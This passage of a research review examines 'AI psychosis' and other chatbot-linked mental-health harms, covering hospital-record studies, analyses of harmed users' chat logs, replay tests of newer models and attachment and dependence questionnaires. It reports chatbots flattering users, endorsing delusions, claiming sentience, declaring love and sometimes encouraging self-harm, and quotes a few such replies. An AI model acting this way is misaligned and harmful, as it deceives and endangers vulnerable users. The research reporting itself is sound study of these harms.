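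The team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains the method. The researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and discarded records that were not about AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the notes of the 73 remaining patients and sorted them into three groups:

- 28 had AI psychosis, which meant that using a chatbot had made their symptoms worse.
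- 17 had used a chatbot in a neutral way, for example to look up recipes.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used generative AI.

The third group, whose delusions featured AI only as a theme, supports Carlbring and Andersson's point that people with psychosis have always worked new technology into their delusions. These patients were as numerous as those whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to have worsened, so counting every delusion about AI as AI psychosis would have doubled the number of cases.

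In the AI psychosis group, 61% of patients were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the neutral users. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger, but they did not differ significantly from the others in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. This agrees with Garety and Freeman's account of the search for an explanation. But age could explain some of the difference, because young people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be in a first episode. Clinicians may also take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years. The groups are also small, and the 61% and 29% figures represent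 17 and 8 patients.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers note that the timing coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. If cases had occurred evenly throughout the study, about 16 would have come after the release, so cases did increase. Other factors could also explain the increase, since far more people were using chatbots by then, and news coverage may have prompted clinicians to record chatbot use they would once have ignored.

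### What part the chatbot played

The Vanderbilt raters also classified each case of AI psychosis by the chatbot's role, using four categories that Torous had proposed with computer scientist Matthew Flathers and patient adviser Spencer Roux. A Russian news report by Oleg Lishchuk, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (2026), gives the definitions and the number of patients in each category.

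| Role | What it means | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsened existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 (64%) |
| Object | The chatbot became the focus of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | The chatbot brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 (11%) |
| Co-author | User and chatbot developed a harmful story over many exchanges | 1 (4%) |

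Torous gives an example of each of the less obvious roles. Someone developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, which makes it the object of the delusion. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. For the co-author role, he cites the case of a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. A chatbot had endorsed his claim to be an assassin and encouraged him to act on his plan.

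The co-author role most closely matches bidirectional belief amplification, but finding only one such case at Vanderbilt is not strong evidence against that account. The raters worked from clinicians' notes, which are unlikely to record who introduced each idea and how the other party developed it. They might have classified the man in his thirties as an amplifier case if his doctors had not had the transcript. The categories also overlap, since a chatbot that reinforces a distorted idea and then adds to it is both an amplifier and a co-author.

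The rarity of catalyst cases favours the models of psychosis over classical folie à deux, which doesn't require the user to have been vulnerable beforehand. Torous also thinks these cases are very rare, based on what he and his colleagues see in their clinics.

But the count depends on where the raters drew the line between a catalyst and an amplifier. Only 11 of the 28 patients had had an earlier psychotic episode, yet the raters classed 18 as amplifier cases, so at least seven of those 18 must have been in a first episode. Their "existing" symptoms were presumably undiagnosed early signs. In Harvard Gazette, Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Counting those seven as catalyst cases would raise the catalyst total from 3 to at least 10. The raters may well have classified them correctly, but a psychiatrist who first meets a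 patient in hospital will often struggle to establish whether the suspicions or the long nights of chatbot use started first.

The student's case counts against a strict vulnerability model, in which only people with a recognisable risk factor can become psychotic. It is compatible with Zubin and Spring's looser stress-vulnerability model, in which enough stress can make even a resilient person ill. Eight weeks of intense chatbot use might have been enough, especially if he was also sleeping badly.

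### Harms other than psychosis

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Olsen and colleagues, looked for a wider range of harms. The researchers searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had used the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. These terms appeared in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and agreed that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health.

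Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Six had problems involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. Fewer had mania, depression, anxiety, or obsessions and compulsions. The researchers stress that the notes cannot show that the chatbot caused these problems, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without the chatbot.

Chatbots also appeared to help some patients. The notes described 32 who had used one for seemingly constructive purposes, such as learning about their illness or talking through problems, and 20 who had used one for practical tasks. Searching only for harm would have made chatbot use among psychiatric patients seem far more dangerous than these notes suggest.

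The eating disorders and compulsions do not fit an account limited to delusions. Someone with an eating disorder can use a chatbot to count calories, and someone with obsessions can ask it repeatedly for reassurance, even if every answer is accurate. Repeated reassurance fits the negative reinforcement part of the addiction model. But psychiatrists already recognise reassurance-seeking as a feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a patient who seeks reassurance from a chatbot may not need a new diagnosis.

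### Why 0.013% is not a population rate

The 28 Vanderbilt cases are 0.013% of the patients who received mental health care there. Everyone in the study was already a patient, and the researchers did not know how many of them used chatbots. This percentage therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of the public, or of chatbot users, who develop AI psychosis.

The records also miss cases. Neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots, so a note usually mentions one only if the patient, a relative or the clinician raised the subject. If a patient keeps their chatbot use secret or sees nothing odd in it, the records may not show it. The Danish search would have missed a note that named only Replika or Character.AI. People who never see a psychiatrist do not appear in the records, and they may include those who recover quickly and those who die before treatment.

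These gaps can change the result a great deal. If a quarter of the Vanderbilt patients used chatbots and clinicians recorded one case in five, there would have been 140 cases among about 54,000 users. That rate, 0.26%, is 20 times the published figure. The rate among the general public could still be much lower, because people in psychiatric care are more likely than others to become psychotic. The 0.26% rate also isn't comparable to OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for ChatGPT's weekly users, which counted possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause.

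Records can also include false positives. A clinician who has read about AI psychosis might blame a chatbot for an illness that was already developing, and the Vanderbilt team classified its cases with a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. Still, missed cases probably outnumber false positives. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard reports a clear rise over time in notes that mention potentially harmful chatbot use, though greater use and greater awareness would both produce such a rise.

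The low numbers also help explain why psychiatrists disagree about how common the problem is. After reading the news, Torous expected a wave of patients, but it did not come. The Vanderbilt clinicians began their study because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Even at Vanderbilt, the 24 cases after GPT-4o's release come to about one a month across a very large medical centre, so an individual psychiatrist could easily go a year without seeing any.

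### Attachment and compulsive use in the records

None of this evidence properly tests attachment theory or the addiction model, because clinicians recorded little about bonds or loss of control. The Vanderbilt study excluded anyone whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, so however badly they suffered, users would not have qualified because they grieved for a deleted companion or lost a job over all-night conversations.

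The individual patients did describe bonds, though mostly in passing. The man in his thirties wrote that as the conversation went on, "I started to feel attached". Looking back, he was frightened by how dependent he had become on ChatGPT's feedback, and said the attachment had pulled him away from other people. He had trusted AI as a source of information before he became attached, after years of reliable use at home and at work. The 26-year-old woman named her chatbot Alfred, after Batman's butler, and had long conversations with it about their evolving relationship "to see if the boy liked me". She did this between her two episodes, while she was apparently free of delusions.

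These remarks can't show whether the bond contributed to the psychosis. Shah and Morrin do not report a measure of the man's attachment anxiety, or say whether he had tried to cut down on using the chatbot before he fell ill. His family and the hospital then cut off his access, which was a chance to see whether he missed the chatbot, as attachment theory predicts, or craved it, as the addiction model predicts. Shah and Morrin tracked his sleep, mood and insight instead.

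Sheffield wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly about their relationship with AI and how much they use it. Olsen and colleagues found patients who had turned to a chatbot for company because they were lonely, but listed this among the seemingly constructive uses.

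## Chat logs from harmed users and tests of chatbots

Chat logs record what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, which clinicians' notes seldom include. The logs can therefore show how often the chatbot flattered the user, claimed to have feelings or declared love.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Others answered a public survey, and journalists referred a few. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the files named the model, GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages and GPT-5 for 12%.

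One user came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, and decided to notify space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing one kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the scores, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, and Gemini's results matched the majority of the human raters on 78% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement,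 was a moderate 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a similar measure.

Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. Among 280 randomly chosen messages, Gemini flagged 49 and most of the human raters flagged 25, so many of the study's rates are probably too high. The table gives the main rates, averaged across the 19 users. The last column shows how many of Gemini's flags the human raters confirmed in the check.

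| Kind of message | Average share of messages | Logs with at least five | Flags confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |
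| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses non-romantic affinity for the chatbot | 21.6% of user messages | 19 | 5 of 12 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 18 | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 | 9 of 12 |

The rate for claims of sentience is fairly reliable, because the raters confirmed nearly all of those flags. The rate for grand significance could be several times too high. The figure for praise includes ordinary encouragement, such as congratulating someone on a month without alcohol.

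Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot restated the user's idea, built on it, and told the user that they were unique and that their thoughts or actions had grand implications. One chatbot told a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." Augustin and colleagues' distinction between agreeing with a belief and adding to it therefore matters in real conversations.

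Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages and violent thoughts in 82. After suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 10% of the time. The researchers give two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and one-third. In their appendix, they count 179 chatbot messages that facilitated violence and 690 that discouraged it. These counts are probably too high, because the raters confirmed only three of ten flags for each.

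### How closely bond and delusion are linked

All 19 users expressed affinity for the chatbot, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A user needed only five such messages to count, even if the log contained thousands, and human checkers rejected most of Gemini's flags for affinity.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. A user who says "I love you" may therefore receive a declaration of love from a chatbot that also seems able to feel it.

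But part of this link comes from the definitions. If a chatbot writes "I love you", the message counts both as romantic interest and as a claim to have feelings. The comparison also mixes different users. Suppose one user's chatbot is romantic in 60% of its replies whatever the user writes, another's never is, and both logs are the same length. Replies to the first user's romantic messages will be romantic at twice the overall rate of 30%, even though those messages changed nothing. The real logs were also uneven. Romantic messages made up 9% of the average user's chatbot replies but more than a fifth of all chatbot replies, so they were concentrated in the longest logs.

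Users also expressed delusions less than half as often as usual just after a romantic message. The coding rules may explain some of this, because they excluded sexual role-play unless the user clearly endorsed a delusion. Still, the logs do not show that romantic exchanges lead users to make more delusional statements in the next few messages.

Romantic messages predicted longer conversations. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through, and found that more than twice as many messages followed a romantic message as a non-romantic one. After a chatbot claimed sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

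It is unclear whether declarations of love keep people talking or whether people who talk for hours eventually become romantic. Loneliness or the start of mania could also cause both the romance and the long conversations. The analysis adjusted for the position of the message but not for differences between users, so someone who would have stayed up all night anyway could produce the same result. The chatbots' safeguards may also weaken in long conversations, in which case length would lead to romance and claims of sentience.

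### How users and chatbots influenced each other

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 users' logs to examine whether delusional messages from one side predict later ones from the other. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that later messages will be delusional. The effect then fades:

effect remaining after t turns = β × exp(−λt)

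Here β is the initial strength of the influence and λ is how fast it fades. When several delusional messages come close together, their effects add up. The table shows the strength of each kind of influence, how many turns it takes to fade by half, and how much the accumulated influence multiplied the odds of a delusional message on average.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
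| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User's earlier messages on later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from a user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The effect fell from 5.68 to about 0.06 after three turns. The effect of a chatbot's own delusional message started weaker, at 1.25, but lasted longer, with about 0.56 remaining after three turns. Once a chatbot had called an idea revolutionary, it tended to keep doing so.

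A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. This supports the account of bidirectional belief amplification, which until then had rested largely on simulated conversations. But the strongest influence was the chatbot's consistency with itself, which is different from giving in to the user's latest message. A chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes would therefore need to be able to retract its earlier statements, and testing one reply at a time would not show whether it can.

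Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows prediction over time but cannot prove cause. Someone who is becoming manic may write stranger messages every hour, whatever the chatbot says. If the chatbot picks up the elation early and exaggerates it, its reply will predict the user's next message without having caused it. A lasting change of subject could also make the chatbot look more consistent with itself than it is. The codes record only what people wrote, so they don't measure how firmly people believed it.

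### Who is missing from the logs

Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy chatbot users who came to no harm. Their study can therefore describe delusional conversations but cannot show what makes them more likely. If chatbots also praise unharmed users in 65% of replies, frequent praise does not distinguish dangerous conversations from safe ones. The same applies to affinity, since many contented users probably thank their chatbot as a friend.

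A larger collection of reports has the same limits. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that harmed users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions. In 46% of these, the person believed that AI was conscious, and in 49% the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but it appeared in only 20% of all 185 accounts, slightly more than creativity or leisure. These findings agree with the logs, but the same support group helped to recruit for both studies, and some people may have contributed to both. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had said the AI was conscious, which probably prompted more reports of that belief.

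Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) partly fill the gap with a study of ordinary users, *Who's in Charge?*. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Among conversations with at least moderate potential to mislead or disempower the user, signs that this had happened were more common when the user was more attached to Claude. These signs included acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

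This is better evidence that the bond matters than anything in the 19 logs, because it compares users with different degrees of attachment. Treating Claude as an authority had a similarly strong association, which fits the belief amplification account, in which the user may trust the chatbot as an expert. But the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow what happened to the user. People already losing touch with reality may also become more attached, so cause and effect are uncertain here too.

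### Replaying the conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how other models would have replied in real delusional conversations. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' transcripts, choosing ones in which the chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. Some of the resulting 677 conversation histories were used for more than one behaviour, so only 589 were unique. For each user message, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 judged. The next test returned to the original transcript, so a sensible reply could not make the rest of the conversation safer.

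The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the original chatbots and five of these models displayed selected behaviours.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorses a delusion | 85.4 | 36.7 | 1.2 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 62.3 |
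| Claims or implies sentience | 81.1 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 90.8 | 50.0 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
| Discusses awakening, emergence or similar themes | 92.6 | 80.6 | 41.1 | 51.8 | 68.5 | 85.3 |
| Praises or encourages the user | 97.9 | 88.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

Comparing newer models with the original replies overstates how much chatbots have improved. The researchers selected excerpts because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so even the same model would probably do better if run again. GPT-4o produced most of the original replies whose model is known, yet when the researchers reran it, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. The original ChatGPT conversations may also have involved memory and hidden instructions that the test left out. It is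 fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o, and endorsement of delusions still fell from 37% to 1%.

Relationship-seeking behaviour was more persistent. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it expressed romantic interest in 21% of its replies in the romantic excerpts. When one user wrote "I love you", the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano answered, "I love you too, baby. So much." The romantic excerpts came from only six users, so the exact rates are uncertain. The results still show that a company can greatly reduce endorsement of delusions while leaving much of the relationship-seeking behaviour in place, and that a chatbot that passes a test for delusions may still encourage a bond.

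Newer or larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba did worse than the smaller. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. In one case, the larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but treated the exchange as role-play in which it was alive through the user's love. Its reply left out this distinction. This is close to the "leaky" fiction that worries Voinea and colleagues, because a user who believes the character is alive never sees the reasoning that treated it as fictional.

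When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations with GPT-5.4, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Each extra 100 messages also raised its relationship-seeking behaviour by about six percentage points and its delusional behaviour by about four. These increases remained after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so consistency with those replies does not fully explain them.

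DelusionEval tested the models through an interface for programmers (an API), while most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour can differ greatly between the two. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model playing a user who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app. Within the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o but was still sycophantic nearly once per turn. In the API results for GPT-5, harmful behaviour was far less common than helpful behaviour, whereas it had been far more common in a test two months earlier. DelusionEval's figures may therefore differ from what users saw in the apps at the time, and they do not cover models released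 since.

### Which frameworks predicted these behaviours

Belief amplification comes closest to predicting the praise, the elaboration of users' ideas and the mutual influence between users and chatbots. Classical folie à deux fits less well. The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, but this doesn't establish that they were the dominant partner, because chatbot replies tend to be longer, leaving more room for a delusional remark, and the rates don't show who introduced each idea.

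Parasocial research and attachment theory predicted that relationship-seeking behaviour would matter. The logs also show that the bond can become the subject of the delusion, a connection neither theory spells out. These users had a chatbot that said it loved them, whereas a television viewer who thinks a presenter loves them must ignore the presenter's silence. Attachment theory also helps explain why some users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. An attachment figure must be irreplaceable, but someone merely addicted to conversation would not need to keep the same chatbot.

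Several users also wanted to protect the chatbot. One promised to stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved", and another believed the chatbot was being tormented. These cases fit well with De Freitas's suggestion that chatbots engage people's motivation to look after others. His suggestion also points to a possible danger that research on comfort-seeking would miss, which is that a user who believes a company is torturing someone they love has a reason to be angry with its staff.

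The logs are less useful for testing the other frameworks. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages, but heavy use alone does not establish addiction, and the codes did not cover failed attempts to stop. Fifteen of the 19 users mentioned having a mental disorder, or believing they had one, in at least five messages, which may indicate prior vulnerability. But when people checked Gemini's flags for such messages, only six in ten were right, and users may be wrong about their own diagnoses. Many of the logs record the time of each message, so researchers could test whether nights without sleep came before the first delusional messages, as the stress-vulnerability model predicts.

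## Surveys, questionnaires and users' own accounts

Chat logs contain little information about how people feel when a chatbot is unavailable or whether they have tried to stop using it, so researchers ask them in questionnaires. They also study what users write about themselves online. Both methods reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist, including the grieving and compulsive users who were largely absent from the hospital records.

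### Measuring attachment to a chatbot

In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) developed a questionnaire, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). They first ran a pilot study to find out whether people use chatbots such as ChatGPT as attachment figures at all. In it, 56 young Chinese adults answered six questions that psychologists normally use to identify whom a person turns to.

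| Attachment function | Is AI among those you... | Yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proximity seeking | most like to spend time with? | 23% |
| | don't like to be away from? | 45% |
| Safe haven | want to be with when upset? | 20% |
| | would count on for advice? | 75% |
| Secure base | would tell first about a success? | 16% |
| | can always count on? | 39% |

Yang and Oshio counted anyone who said yes to either question in a pair as using AI for that function. By this rule, 52% sought proximity to AI and 77% used it as a safe haven. But the 77% comes almost entirely from the question about advice, and people can take advice from a professional without being attached to them. Only 11 of the 56 people wanted to be with AI when they were upset. Yang and Oshio also report that 75% used AI as a secure base, but their own data contradict this. Nine people said yes to one of those questions and 22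 to the other, so at most 31 people, or 55%, can have said yes to either.

In a second pilot study, 63 people rated 20 statements about AI, most of them adapted from questionnaires about romantic partners and pets. Yang and Oshio kept seven after factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in the same way. Four measure attachment anxiety towards AI. One of these is "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection", and the others concern asking AI for intimacy and commitment, needing its affection to feel accepted, and wishing its feelings were as strong as one's own. The remaining three measure attachment avoidance: "I don't feel comfortable opening up to AI", "I prefer not to be too close to AI" and "I prefer not to show AI how I feel deep down".

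All four anxiety statements are about wanting affection, and none is about losing the chatbot, although fear of abandonment is central to attachment anxiety between people. Yang and Oshio reason that people seldom worry about AI abandoning them. That may be true of ChatGPT users in general, but EHARS could miss the fears of someone whose companion chatbot is about to change or shut down.

For the formal study, Yang and Oshio recruited 265 people and kept 242 valid responses. The average score for anxiety towards AI was 2.26 out of 7, so the typical participant did not want affection from a chatbot. The average for avoidance was 3.95.

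The study gives only weak support to the idea that people bring their usual attachment style to a chatbot. A correlation measures how closely two scores go together, from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation they have in common. Anxiety towards AI had a correlation of 0.17 with attachment anxiety towards people, so the two shared about 3% of their variation. The correlation for avoidance was zero. People who scored high on anxiety towards AI had somewhat lower self-esteem (−0.24), but they did not use AI more often (−0.03). How much someone wants emotionally from a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how often they use it.

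Waseda University's press statement *Attachment Theory* (2025) cautions that the research findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI. It also says that nearly 75% of participants turned to AI for advice and 39% saw it as a dependable presence. Those percentages come from the first pilot study, where they represent 42 and 22 people.

### Attachment anxiety and problematic use

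A larger survey found a much stronger link between attachment anxiety and bonds with AI. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 504 people in China with an average age of 22. They measured attachment anxiety in close relationships, emotional attachment to the chatbot, the tendency to anthropomorphise ("I think AI is alive") and problematic use ("I tried to reduce my use of CAI but was unsuccessful", where CAI means conversational AI).

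Attachment anxiety correlated at 0.48 with problematic use and 0.50 with emotional attachment to the chatbot. Emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80, which is very high for two supposedly different things.

Heng and Zhang then tested whether emotional attachment could explain why anxious people reported more problematic use. For someone with an average tendency to anthropomorphise, each extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.445 more points of emotional attachment. Each extra point of emotional attachment went with 0.384 more points of problematic use. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through emotional attachment:

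0.445 × 0.384 = 0.171

The total link was 0.260 points, so emotional attachment accounted for about two thirds of it. Heng and Zhang report 38.7%, which does not match these coefficients.

The link between attachment anxiety and problematic use also depended on users' tendency to anthropomorphise. The table, calculated from Heng and Zhang's results, shows how many points problematic use rose for each extra point of attachment anxiety, with both measured on scales of 1 to 5. "Low" and "high" mean about one point below and above the average tendency to anthropomorphise.

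| Part of the link | Low | Average | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through emotional attachment | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Among people who readily saw AI as human, attachment anxiety mattered about four times as much as it did among those who did not. Heng and Zhang recommend offering anxious people a chatbot that seems less human, which should be safer for them if the pattern is causal.

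But the same numbers could arise in other ways. For example, someone who cannot stop talking to a chatbot may grow fond of it, start to see it as alive and become less secure with other people. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes this pattern as a group of related variables, "not a demonstrated developmental sequence". Heng and Zhang also say their survey cannot establish cause.

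It is also unclear why general attachment anxiety was so much more closely related to the bond with AI in this survey (0.50) than in Yang and Oshio's (0.17). Both surveys questioned mainly young Chinese adults in the spring of 2024. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. Heng and Zhang used a scale from marketing research to measure the strength of people's emotional bond with the chatbot, while EHARS records whether people want more affection from it. Someone could feel a strong bond without wanting more affection.

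*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) provides better evidence because it does not rely only on what people say about their own use. It compared 168 people's answers to an attachment questionnaire with 19,930 messages from their ChatGPT histories. People high in attachment anxiety showed more dependence on ChatGPT and more emotional engagement with it. Participants' messages also reflected their attachment styles, so a company could in principle identify anxious users and exploit them. The study cannot show whether the anxiety led to the dependence.

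The results for avoidant people are mixed, and attachment theory did not make a clear prediction about them. In the ChatGPT study, they were less likely to trust the chatbot. *The Influence of Attachment Style Variations on Problematic Use of AI Chatbots*, a survey of 534 people, linked avoidance to problematic use mainly through social anxiety. One avoidant student interviewed for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* said AI could serve "as a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being". Distrust and heavy use may both be common among avoidant people, since someone can confide in a chatbot because they don't regard it as a partner. The interviews covered only seven students, none of whom described themselves as anxiously attached.

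### Measuring dependence

Heng and Zhang measured problematic use with six questions that other researchers had adapted from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. That scale has one question for each of Griffiths's six components of addiction. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such adaptations overlook what is distinctive about chatbot use, such as letting the chatbot do one's thinking.

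They tried to do better by interviewing 31 Chinese students who rated themselves as highly dependent. From the interviews and older questionnaires, they wrote 51 statements on eight themes, including "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing", and tested them on 547 students. The final scale has 20 statements in four groups: lack of control, withdrawal, improved mood and negative impact. Neither intimacy nor outsourced thinking remained a separate group, so the result again looks much like a general scale of internet addiction. This may be because dependence on chatbots resembles other addictions, or because most of the older questionnaires were about addiction, which would be the circular reasoning that Vasiliu warns about.

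In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) present a narrower scale of five questions, meant to measure emotional dependence separately from practical use and time spent. They tested it on 5,855 people and found that the answers formed a single factor, meaning that people who scored high on one question tended to score high on the others. The scale also worked the same way for both sexes and at different stages of schooling. This makes it promising for large surveys, but consistent answers are not proof that high scorers are suffering any harm.

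Scores on another dependence scale showed little link with anxiety or depression. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) asked 200 students in Paraguay eight questions, including whether they trusted a chatbot too much and struggled to manage without it. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the students' backgrounds and studies. Dependence scores had no significant link with depression. Some high scorers may simply have relied on a chatbot for coursework.

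The July 2026 review by Dagnino and colleagues concludes that the field is fragmented. Researchers had adapted questionnaires about social media, smartphones, computers and fast food. Five of the eight studies that examined emotional dependence measured it with addiction scales. Seventeen of the 37 studies came from China, and more than half sampled students, so their findings may partly reflect the pressures of university life in China. The reviewers want new scales designed for AI, with separate measures of heavy use and actual impairment.

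The problem has continued since the review. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese adults and measured dependence by combining six indicators. Some, such as impaired control and continued use, are typical of addiction. Another, feeling understood by the chatbot, is closer to a bond, so two people could get the same total for very different reasons.

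### When attachment and addiction scales overlap

Attachment scales and dependence scales sometimes contain nearly the same question. The table compares statements and questions that researchers have used for each.

| Subject | Attachment | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being without it | AI is among those "you don't like to be away from" | "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" |
| Closeness | "Strong emotional bond with the conversational AI" | "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" |
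| Low mood | AI is among those you want to be with when upset | Using AI improves a bad mood |
| Loss of control | No close equivalent | "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" |

Only the last row clearly separates addiction from a bond. The two dependence statements about discomfort and friendship come from a questionnaire that Dagnino and colleagues criticise for mixing loss of control with emotional attachment.

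Shared questions can create a correlation on their own. Suppose an attachment scale has four questions and a dependence scale has six, and that two of the questions are identical. Suppose also that the answers to different questions are unrelated and vary equally. The correlation between the total scores would then be:

number of shared questions / √(4 × 6) = 2 / 4.9 = 0.41

A researcher could easily report this correlation as evidence that attachment leads to addiction, although the scales share only the two repeated questions. In real scales, the overlapping questions are usually similar rather than identical, so the effect should be smaller, but it pushes the correlation in the same direction.

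Overlap may therefore have inflated Heng and Zhang's correlation of 0.80. Their attachment scale had four questions and their dependence scale had six. The dependence scale covered withdrawal, which users might report because they miss a chatbot they love, even if they haven't lost control of their use. The overlap is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. People also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind, which could have raised all the correlations in the survey.

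Researchers could remove the overlapping questions and recalculate the correlation. If attachment still predicted failed attempts to stop, missed work or lost sleep, the link would be much more convincing.

### Three patterns of compulsive use

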